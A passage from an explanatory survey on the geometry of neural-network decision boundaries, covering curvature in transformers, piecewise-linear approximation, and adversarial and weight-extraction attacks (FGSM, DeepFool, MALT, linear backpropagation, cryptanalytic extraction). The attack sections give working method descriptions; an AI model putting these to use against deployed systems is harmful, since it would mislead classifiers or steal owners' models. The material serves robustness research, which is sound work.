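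Normalisation is also nonlinear. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and most models then multiply each entry by a learned constant. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (6, 8) into almost exactly the same vector, whereas a linear function would double its output. Unlike batch normalisation at inference, RMSNorm computes its divisor from the input itself. If a ReLU unit followed RMSNorm, it would switch where w·RMSNorm(x) + b = 0. This surface is a flat hyperplane if b = 0, but otherwise, ignoring ε, it is part of a cone around the direction of w and is curved in three or more dimensions.

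### Why the boundary is generally curved

These components rule out more than exact piecewise linearity because they are real-analytic, which means that near each input the function equals its Taylor series around that input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this for softmax, attention and LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends the result to a whole transformer with GELU or SiLU, showing that its output scores are analytic functions of an instruction's embeddings. This follows because analytic functions remain analytic when they are added, multiplied, composed, or divided by an analytic function that is never zero.

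If two analytic functions agree on any small ball, they agree everywhere. A score difference that was affine on one small ball would therefore be affine over the entire embedding space. Current models normalise the last hidden vector, which limits its length and hence the size of the logits. The score difference is then bounded, and the only bounded affine functions are constants. So unless the scores of two tokens always differ by the same amount, a smooth transformer has no linear regions, however small.

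The same reasoning applies to flat pieces of the boundary. If a patch of the boundary between two tokens were exactly flat, the score difference would be zero on that patch. The score difference is still analytic when restricted to the hyperplane containing the patch, so it would have to be zero on the whole hyperplane. An exact symmetry between the two tokens could produce such a hyperplane, but small random changes to the weights would normally destroy it. The boundary in embedding space is therefore generally curved everywhere. In models with expert routing, sparse attention or squared ReLU, the argument holds only within a region where the same experts, positions and units are active.

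Some researchers still analyse transformers in terms of linear regions. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, the few numbers in a network's hidden vectors that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The paper assumes ReLU in its theory and counts how many units change sign within a small neighbourhood of an input. In Pythia 160M, a small language model that uses GELU, setting the six largest activations to zero raised this count from 2,483 to 3,256 and reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations changed little.

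A GELU unit bends most where its input changes sign, so the number of sign changes may be a useful measure of how strongly the function bends near an input. But a sign change in a GELU model does not separate two affine regions. Removing the large activations also halved the model's accuracy, which makes it harder to attribute the lost robustness to the extra sign changes.

### Approximation by flat pieces

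A piecewise-linear function with enough pieces can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, even one that bends sharply everywhere. The common claim that a smooth network's boundary is approximately piecewise linear is therefore uninformative without further detail. For example, a regular polygon with 100 sides inscribed in a circle of radius 1 stays within 0.0005 of the circle, but the circle is still curved. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly separates theorems that some network can approximate a function from bounds on how large the network must be.

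The claim is informative if it limits the number or size of the pieces at a stated error. For x² between 0 and 1, joining equally spaced points on the curve with n straight lines leaves a maximum error of 1/(4n²), so ten pieces give 0.0025. Queiruga derived the same rate for one-layer ReLU networks with a single input, and an error proportional to 1/n³ for ReLU-gated units. When he fitted a smooth curve with up to 50 units, the measured exponents were −2.13 for ReLU units and −3.08 for gated ones. On a synthetic problem with five inputs, they were only −0.55 and −1.00. At those rates, halving the error takes about 3.5 times as many ReLU units but only twice as many gated ones. He tested only shallow networks on small problems, so we cannot infer from his results how many flat pieces a language model would need.

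The guarantees become very weak in high dimensions. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks and Continuous Piecewise Linear Functions*, Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) bound the error of approximating a convex function of limited steepness by the maximum of p affine functions. For T tokens with n numbers each, the bound is proportional to p^(−2/(nT)). With ten tokens of 512 numbers each, halving the bound requires multiplying p by 2^2560, which is more than 10^770. The bound covers a whole class of functions, and a particular model may need far fewer pieces. Showing that would require measurement, because the theorem gives no practical limit.

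A piecewise-linear approximation with only a small error in the scores may still be inadequate for explanation. If it stays within 0.01 of the true score difference, its boundary can lie anywhere that the true score difference is between −0.01 and 0.01. This band reaches about 0.01 to either side of the true boundary where the gradient has length 1, but about 10 to either side where the gradient has length 0.001 over a long stretch. The gradients of the two functions can also differ greatly, as in the earlier example of a line with a small, rapid ripple. An approximation meant to justify gradient-based explanations therefore also needs a bound on the error in the gradient.

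### What transformers can represent

Gu and colleagues' main results concern the opposite question of how well transformers can imitate piecewise-linear functions. Their construction uses attention to compute a maximum. When the values equal the scores, attention that gives all its weight to the highest score (hardmax) outputs the largest score. Softmax attention approximates this output when the scores are multiplied by a large constant λ before the weights are computed. For scores of 2 and 1, the weighted average is 1.731 with λ = 1 and 1.99995 with λ = 10.

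Any continuous piecewise-linear function is the difference of two maxima of affine functions, the form that Piwek and colleagues used to count boundary pieces. Gu and colleagues prove that a hardmax transformer can reproduce any such function exactly on a bounded set by stacking attention layers that compute maxima. A softmax transformer can approximate it to within any chosen error ε, with λ growing in proportion to 1/ε. Even for a function with two linear regions and an input of two tokens with two numbers each, their formula for the general construction gives 1,533 layers. This is an upper bound, and smaller networks may suffice.

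They also prove that the number of linear regions a transformer can realise grows exponentially with depth. Here, an architecture realises a number of regions if, with suitable weights, it can approximate a function that has that many. They state that transformers are not themselves piecewise-linear functions, so these regions belong to the approximated function, whereas in a ReLU network they would belong to the network's own function.

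The theorems show that smooth transformers can have nearly flat boundaries, but not that training produces such transformers. The proofs use hand-chosen weights that make attention nearly all-or-nothing, and the paper includes no measurements of trained models. The architecture also differs from current language models in having ReLU feed-forward blocks and no normalisation.

### Flat walls in the final layer

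One part of a language model does have exactly flat boundaries. The last step computes the logits W_j·h + b_j from the final hidden vector h, so in the space of hidden vectors it is a linear classifier with one class per token. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the resulting regions as Laguerre cells. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to the nearest of a set of centres. In a Laguerre diagram, each centre c_j also has a weight ν_j, and a point belongs to the centre with the smallest ‖h − c_j‖² − ν_j. Ma and Wolfinger choose

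c_j = W_j / 2 and ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖² / 4.

Expanding the square gives ‖h − c_j‖² − ν_j = ‖h‖² − (W_j·h + b_j). The term ‖h‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest weighted distance. The cells are therefore exactly the same convex polyhedra as for any linear classifier. In the many models without an output bias, the walls are also flat just before a final RMSNorm, because dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which is highest.

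These walls are flat in the space of hidden vectors, but the earlier layers make them curved in the space of embeddings. For example, if those layers computed h = (x1, x2 − x1²), the flat wall h2 = 0 would correspond to the parabola x2 = x1².

Ma and Wolfinger extend the linear description to the earlier layers, starting with a transformer that takes a single token as input and uses piecewise-linear activation functions. With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so attention is linear and the network is piecewise linear. For smooth activation functions, they invoke the universal approximation theorem to show that ReLU networks can replace the activation functions with an error below any chosen ε on a given dataset. If ε is small enough compared with the gaps between the top two logits, the replacement also preserves every prediction on that dataset.

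This is the unrestricted kind of approximation. Ma and Wolfinger do not state how many ReLU units a replacement would need, and they did not measure its error in their experiments. Their theorem also leaves out normalisation. They remark that RMSNorm preserves which region a vector belongs to, which is true of regions established by earlier layers. But the function that follows is no longer affine on those regions, because each block adds the output of a nonlinear operation to the vector.

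For longer texts, Ma and Wolfinger split each attention block's output at a position into two parts. The first part is what the block would output if that position attended only to itself, and it is linear. They call the rest transport because it moves the hidden vector from one region to another. The two parts add up exactly to the original output, but the transport still contains the softmax weights, which they describe as difficult to approximate with piecewise-linear operations. The decomposition therefore does not make the model a piecewise-linear function of the whole text.

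Their experiments test a method they call the Geometric Lens for reading hidden vectors. It runs the hidden vector from some layer through the remaining layers, with every position attending only to itself. They tried it on prompts in which a misleading remark about two cities precedes a question about a third. On the language model Phi-2, the lens at layer 20 recovered the right city in 31–56% of cases, depending on the city, whereas the model's own answer was right in at most 1%. This suggests that the middle layers contain information that the final answer does not reflect. But the lens uses the model's original smooth layers, not the ReLU replacements. It would assign the same tokens if the regions had curved walls, so its success is not evidence that the walls are flat.

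### Boundaries between texts

A point between two token embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) starts from the fact that a fixed vocabulary and maximum length allow only a finite number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, changing one token of a ten-token prompt can produce any of 1,519,350 other prompts. Small steps along a gradient are possible in embedding space, but editing the text always means jumping to another embedding. How well the gradient predicts the effect of an edit depends on how close to linear the model is over the whole jump.

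A language model also chooses each token of its answer separately, and each choice has its own decision boundary, which depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a boundary for the complete answer, as the set of prompts for which two output sequences tie as the most probable. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For one-token answers, the definition reduces to the usual next-token boundary.

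The two kinds of boundary can differ. Suppose that the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations have probability 0.5 each, and after B, one has 0.9 and another 0.1. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A, but the most likely whole sequence starts with B, with probability 0.36 against 0.30 for each sequence starting with A. Changing the temperature, which makes sampling more or less random, can change which sequence is most likely, because language models normally apply it to each token. At a temperature of 0.5, the best sequence starting with A would have a probability of about 0.35 and the best one starting with B about 0.30, so the order reverses. Liang and colleagues argue that changing the temperature preserves the order of the sequences, which is true if the temperature rescales the probabilities of whole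 sequences instead.

Liang and colleagues measure how close a prompt is to the boundary by squaring the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely sequences. They call this the decision potential, and it is zero exactly on the boundary. Because the set of prompts is finite, there may be no prompt at which two sequences tie exactly. The potential measures how close the two sequences are in log-probability, not how much the prompt would have to change to get a different answer.

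Computing the potential exactly is impossible for long answers. Liang and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 10^169,790 possible outputs, each with its own decision region. They instead sample K answers and compare the two most probable in the sample. In their tests with Llama 3.2 1B, a sample of 10,000 kept the error below 64 with 90% confidence, compared with a reference estimate from 20,000 samples. This error can be large in practice. Because the potential is a squared difference, a prompt exactly on the boundary could receive an estimate close to 64, which would mean one answer is about 3,000 times as probable as the other. Sampling is even less reliable for long answers. If the most probable answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples miss it 99% of the time, so Liang and colleagues suggest analysing one token at a time in such cases.

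Their maps show the potential as contour lines over a plane, and they conclude that safety training makes the boundary "smoother and flatter". They estimated the heights at the tested prompts from the model, but they reduced the prompts to two dimensions and filled the gaps by interpolation. The shape of the surface between prompts therefore depends on the interpolation method, and the maps cannot show whether the boundary in embedding space is flat or curved.

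## Attacks that treat the boundary as flat

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a famous case in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence after an imperceptible change. Most methods for finding such changes compute a gradient and take a step as if the classifier were linear. Many then recalculate the gradient at the new point and repeat. Their success doesn't show that decision boundaries are nearly flat, because an attack needs only one small change that works, and a rough direction is often enough to find it. Attacks that recover a network's weights from its outputs are much more demanding, because they have to locate the kinks between its linear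 regions precisely.

### The linear explanation

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are instead too linear. Their argument has four premises:

1. Input features have limited precision. An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that.
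2. In a linear model, tiny changes add up. If every feature changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
3. This total grows with the number of features, although the change to each feature stays the same. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by εmn.
4. Deep networks are close enough to linear that the same kind of change works on them.

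Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, every weight is +1 or −1, and each feature changes by ε = 0.01. If every change is aligned with the sign of its weight, each feature contributes 0.01 and the score moves by 10. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.32. An input with a score of 5 is safe from random noise of this size but not from an aligned change.

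More features make a linear model more vulnerable only if the scores of ordinary inputs grow more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose we replace every pixel of an image with four identical pixels and give each the original weight. The sum of the absolute weights quadruples, but in a model without a constant term the image's score quadruples too, so the ε needed to change the class stays the same. Slower growth in the scores is plausible for natural images, whose pixels are not arranged to match the signs of the weights, but it is an additional assumption about the data.

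The claim that deep networks are close enough to linear is empirical. Goodfellow and colleagues support it partly by pointing to how people design networks. People design ReLU units to behave linearly because that makes them easier to train, and they do the same with maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions. They also tune networks with smooth, S-shaped sigmoid units so that the units stay mostly in the range where the curve is nearly straight.

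Exact piecewise linearity cannot fill this gap, because the linear regions are too small. One of the paper's experiments changes each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.25, a straight-line distance of 7. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the edge of its region was roughly 1/N in a network with N units, so a change of length 7 would normally cross a great many regions. The explanation therefore requires the gradient to stay similar from one region to the next. Later researchers measured this similarity directly.

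### The fast gradient sign method

The linear explanation leads directly to an attack. Let J(x, y) be the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. To first order, a change η to the input gives

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J·η.

If no feature may change by more than ε, each term of the product ∇J·η is largest when the feature changes by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The best change under this approximation is therefore

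η = ε sign(∇J).

This is the fast gradient sign method, often abbreviated to FGSM. It needs only one backward pass.

With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by a negative number. Confident predictions make that number tiny, but taking signs removes its size, so the step is as large for a confident prediction as for a doubtful one. If the classifier is also linear, no other change within the limit does more damage. With more classes, the gradient of the loss is

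∇J = Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇f_j − ∇f_y),

an average of score-difference gradients in which each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. The step therefore heads mainly towards the most probable rivals, which may not have the nearest boundaries.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Misclassified | Average confidence when wrong |
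|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The units of an RBF network respond only near a stored centre, so its score does not keep rising as an input moves in one direction. The network made fewer errors, almost none of them confident, which fits the linear explanation. But an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, far larger than the precision limit the argument relies on. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this value by noting that MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the changed images. The GoogLeNet example uses an ε of 0.007, which fits the argument better.

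They also applied adversarial training to a maxout network, mixing ordinary images with fresh FGSM examples. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Similar control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, as we would expect from the example with 1,000 features. Adversarial training with a larger network also reduced the error on ordinary test images, to 0.78%.

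The 17.9% figure measures resistance only to this attack. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that networks that seemed robust after adversarial training turned out to rely on gradient masking, in which the gradient stops being useful to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Training on single-step attacks can also fail suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes models that remain accurate on ordinary images while their accuracy under attack falls to near zero.

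Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another, and often into the same wrong class. They suggested that networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples with a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks. This is evidence of a shared linear component, but they acknowledge that this component does not explain all the errors that transfer.

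### DeepFool

FGSM takes a single step of a size chosen in advance. DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that alters the class. It applies the distance formula for linear classifiers repeatedly:

1. For each rival class, compute the difference between its score and the original class's score, together with the gradient of that difference, at the current point.
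2. Divide the size of each difference by the length of its gradient. This gives the distance to the linearised boundary, the hyperplane where the first-order approximation of the score difference is zero.
3. Step straight to the nearest linearised boundary.
4. If the predicted class has not changed, start again from the new point.

Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. The two-class version is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function of many variables. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the search as greedy and say it may not find the smallest change.

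The two-input example shows how DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point. At (0.5, −0.1), the score difference g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) is 1.5. The ReLU for x2 is off, so the gradient is (−1, 0) and the linearised boundary is the line x1 = 2. DeepFool steps to (2, −0.1), where g = 0, and stops there, 1.5 from the starting point. The nearest boundary point is (1.3, 0.7), on the diagonal piece, at a distance of about 1.13, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by about a third.

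The linear approximation is exact along the whole step, and (2, −0.1) is on the boundary. DeepFool misses the nearest part of the boundary because that part lies in another linear region, across a kink only 0.1 from the starting point, and the gradient at the start contains no information about that region. From (0.5, 0.1), where both ReLUs are on, DeepFool goes straight to the nearest boundary point, (1.2, 0.8), at a distance of 0.99. At (−0.1, −0.1) the gradient is zero, so DeepFool cannot take a step, although the boundary is 1.56 away.

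FGSM does worse from (0.5, −0.1). The derivative with respect to x2 is zero there, so FGSM changes only x1 and needs an ε of 1.5 to reach the boundary. Raising both features by 0.8 would be enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and an older, much slower optimisation method on real images. The table gives the average straight-line length of the change each method made to the image, as a percentage of the length of the image vector. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

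| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM | Slow optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not tested |

DeepFool needed fewer than three steps on average. It took 0.11 seconds per image on LeNet, compared with over four seconds for the slow method.

The comparison with FGSM exaggerates how much better DeepFool's directions are. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when we measure straight-line length. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel instead, and adapted DeepFool accordingly, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. They also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so they changed many images more than necessary.

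These results also don't show how close DeepFool comes to the smallest possible change, because any successful attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The close agreement with the slow method on CIFAR-10 is encouraging, but both methods could miss the same nearer piece of the boundary. An explanation that uses the nearest adversarial example found as its reference point could miss it too.

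DeepFool's smaller changes were more useful for further training. Five extra epochs on DeepFool examples lowered the test error of the CIFAR-10 network in the table from 11.5% to 11.2%, while the same training on FGSM examples raised it to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's changes were too large, sometimes turning an image of one digit into an image of another. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's changes also reduced the benefit to robustness, which supports their explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that FGSM training improved accuracy, but they trained with a modified loss from the start.

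### Choosing a target class

Most current attacks on image classifiers use projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves any feature that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. A targeted version tries to make the classifier output a chosen class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that some classes need much larger changes than others. The choice of class therefore matters, because attacking all 999 wrong ImageNet classes would take too long.

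*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the standard test of robustness. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (APGD) that need no manual tuning, and one of these is targeted. The third, FAB, uses the local linear approximation to choose a target at every step, as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square, is a random search that needs no gradients. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

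Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the targets differently. For an input x of class i, they rank each rival class k by

(f_i(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖,

the score gap divided by the gradient gap, and attack the classes with the smallest values. This is the distance to each linearised boundary, so it is the same quantity that DeepFool uses. The best target may therefore not be the class with the second-highest logit. DeepFool recalculates this ranking after each step, whereas MALT calculates it once, at the original image, and leaves the actual search to APGD.

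MALT ranks the 100 rival classes with the highest logits and targets the nine it ranks highest. It succeeded on two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack had failed, by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 gave the same overall result on the network that Melamed and colleagues tried.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, robust accuracy was up to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack on three CIFAR-100 networks and equal on a fourth. On five ImageNet networks, with a limit of 4/255, it was 0.02 to 0.06 points lower under MALT. MALT therefore fooled a network on at most seven more of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and three more of the 5,000 ImageNet test images. It also succeeded on every image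 where AutoAttack did.

MALT was about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. For an image that resists every attack, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes through the network and MALT needs 1,900. Most of this saving comes from leaving attacks out, since AutoAttack's targeted APGD alone takes 1,800 passes. The better ranking lets MALT drop the other three attacks without losing any successes.

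This is evidence that gradients at the original image help predict which boundary an attack can reach. It is weaker evidence that they predict the distance, because a ranking can be right even when every distance is wrong by a similar factor. The formula also measures straight-line distance, while the tests limit the change to each pixel value. For a linear model under that limit, the correct divisor would be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient gap's entries. MALT works without this correction, which suggests that an approximate ranking is enough. Melamed and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes along an attack's path, which is a more direct test of near-linearity.

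AutoAttack remains the standard evaluation on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, but RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks. In its CIFAR-100 table, MALT gives the lowest known robust accuracy for the networks ranked first and fifth, at 42.66% and 38.77%, compared with 42.67% and 38.83% under AutoAttack. Researchers often accept larger errors than this to save computation. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

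### A false gradient that works better

If networks trained on the same task share a linear component, an attack that follows this component more closely should transfer better to other networks. Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested this in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by removing all the ReLUs from the last two blocks of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks that took many small FGSM steps on this altered network fooled a wide ResNet 76.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for attacks made on the original. But the success rate of single-step attacks fell from 39.5% to 28.7%, because removing the ReLUs had also reduced the network's accuracy. After a suitable amount of retraining, both kinds of attack transferred better than before.

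Guo and colleagues then avoided the damage with linear backpropagation, which runs the network normally to compute its output but ignores the later ReLUs when computing the gradient. This amounts to deleting the matrices D_l for those layers from the formula for a ReLU network's weights, W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ··· D_1 W_1, so units that are off contribute to the gradient as if they were on. The result is not the network's gradient at any input.

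Adversarial examples made with this false gradient transferred much better. With an ε of 0.05, ordinary multi-step attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fooled five other networks 38.6% of the time on average, and linear backpropagation raised this to 75.5%. The best competing method reached 67.8%. Combining linear backpropagation with two competing methods raised the average to 84.7%.

The two-input example suggests one reason why a false gradient can help. At (0.5, −0.1), the true gradient is (−1, 0), which led DeepFool to a point 1.5 away. Ignoring the ReLUs gives (−1, −1), which includes the second unit even though it is off at the starting point. Moving against this gradient turns that unit on after a distance of about 0.14 and leads to (1.3, 0.7), the nearest boundary point. The same direction is worse than the true gradient's from (0.5, −5), where the second unit stays off. It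 reaches the boundary after a distance of 2.12, compared with 1.5 for the true gradient.

The false gradient sometimes worked better even on the network used to compute it. With an ε of 0.03, single-step attacks on VGG-19 itself succeeded 66.7% of the time with the true gradient and 92.5% with linear backpropagation. If the network had been nearly linear over that distance, the true gradient would have been very hard to beat. Guo and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as "partially verified", but their results support a particular version of it, in which networks share a coarse linear trend that the exact gradient at one image captures poorly.

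They suggest that linear backpropagation is a case of a known technique that replaces an operation with a smoother or simpler one only when computing gradients. Attacks using this technique have also corrected RobustBench results. For the CIFAR-100 network ranked second, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 44.78%, but APGD with such a replacement lowered it to 42.25%. That correction is far larger than either of MALT's corrections on the same leaderboard.

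### Recovering weights from kinks

Model extraction is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to recover a network's weights by querying it and observing its outputs. For ReLU networks, the main methods rely on exact piecewise linearity, because they find where a unit switches on or off by looking for kinks in the output.

In the two-input example with x2 = 1, g stays at 1 as x1 increases from −1 to 0 and then falls with a slope of −1. The kink at x1 = 0 shows that some unit switches there. Similar kinks appear along the whole line x1 = 0, and this line determines the unit's weights and bias up to an overall factor. With more inputs, the hyperplane where a first-layer unit switches determines its weights in the same way.

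Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to deeper layers. They studied fully connected ReLU networks in which every linear region has a different affine function. They proved that, in almost all such networks, the surface where a unit switches on or off bends exactly where it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer. The angle of the bend depends on the weight connecting the two units. If the surfaces of every pair of connected units intersect, the arrangement of linear regions therefore determines the number of layers and units and all the weights of the hidden layers.

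Two ambiguities always remain. Reordering the units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, ReLU(2·x1)/2 equals ReLU(x1). In their experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

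Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated recovering a network's weights as a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. Their attack recovered weights about a million times more precisely than earlier attacks, with a hundredth of the queries. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) extended the approach to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. Converting the logits to probabilities does not hide the kinks, because the softmax is smooth and preserves any abrupt change of slope.

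Later attacks use only the predicted class. The attacker cannot observe the slope of the output but can find points on the decision boundary, where the class changes. The boundary bends where units switch. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) recounts how using these bends reduced the running time of such attacks from exponential to polynomial, although *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions the polynomial-time result.

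Some units leave no usable trace because they switch without bending the boundary. The recovery procedure in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) also requires that no other unit switches at the same point, that the boundary still separates the same two classes, and that the unit's surface is not parallel to the boundary there. The networks in this line of work are small. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which uses boundary normals to work out which side of its hyperplane a unit is on, shrinks MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 8 by 8 pixels.

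Numerical precision is another limit, because an attacker has to distinguish a real kink from rounding error. Published attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while a 16-bit number carries only about three. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks therefore do not apply to the larger, 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. An attack such as projected gradient descent tolerates far more error, because a slightly wrong gradient usually still points in a useful direction.

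*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction to smooth activation functions that become nearly linear away from a narrow curved zone, including GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid. For example, GELU(4) differs from ReLU(4) by only about 0.0001. Smooth functions had seemed to rule out extraction for several years, and the 2023 paper on polynomial-time extraction excluded them because they have no kinks. The 2026 attack compares the nearly linear zones on either side of the curve and uses higher-order derivatives in place of kinks. The paper reports that parts of the recovery were easier for several activation functions than for ReLU.

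Extraction therefore does not always require exact piecewise linearity, but it does require units whose nonlinearity has a known and recognisable form. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) addresses only the feed-forward part of a transformer, so it does not show that an attacker can extract a complete language model, in which attention and normalisation mix the effects of many units.

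### Why iterative attacks do not need a flat boundary

An attack that takes many small steps succeeds if the steps keep lowering the original class's lead until another class overtakes it. A small enough step lowers the lead whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest decrease. The attack recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can succeed even if the gradient changes completely between the start and the end of the path.

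Taking several steps also helps to reveal nonlinearity. In a two-class linear model, a single FGSM step is the best possible change within a given limit, so further steps would add nothing. On VGG-19, with an ε of 0.03, Guo and colleagues' single-step attacks with the true gradient succeeded 66.7% of the time and their multi-step attacks 99.96%. Melamed and colleagues likewise take the greater success of multi-step attacks as a sign that standard classifiers are not entirely linear over such distances.

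DeepFool can converge to the nearest boundary point even when the boundary has no flat pieces. With ReLU gates, the two-input example becomes g(x) = 2 − x1² − x2² where both features are positive, and its boundary there is a quarter of a circle. From (2, 2), DeepFool steps to (1.25, 1.25), (1.025, 1.025) and about (1.0003, 1.0003), converging on the nearest boundary point, (1, 1). Each step points in the right direction even though the linearised boundary is in the wrong place. On the original example, whose boundary has three exactly flat pieces, the perturbation DeepFool found from (0.5, −0.1) was a third too long.

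## How flat boundaries are near real inputs

An iterative attack can succeed whether or not the boundary is flat, so success rates are weak evidence of its shape near ordinary inputs. To study the shape more directly, some researchers compare the gradient at an input with the gradient at points on the way to the boundary, and others measure how much the boundary bends. These two measures can disagree. For g = x1 + x1³, the boundary is the flat surface x1 = 0, but the gradient changes on the way to it. At x1 = 2, the score is 10 and its derivative is 13, so the formula for a linear classifier gives a distance of 0.77 to the boundary instead of 2.

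### Three scales around an input

How linear a network looks depends on how far we move from the input. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, distinguish three scales. They consider an input x with d features, scaled so that its length is √d:

- The microscopic scale covers changes much shorter than 1, over which few ReLU units switch. Melamed and colleagues use the term more strictly, for changes so small that no unit switches and the network is exactly affine.
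- The mesoscopic scale covers changes much shorter than √d. It includes the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example.
- The macroscopic scale covers changes comparable to √d, such as the difference between two unrelated images.

For the colour images in CIFAR-10, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and √d is about 55.

A network f is nearly linear at the middle scale if changing the input x by any δ much shorter than √d changes the gradient by only a small fraction of its length, so that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ is much smaller than ‖∇f(x)‖.

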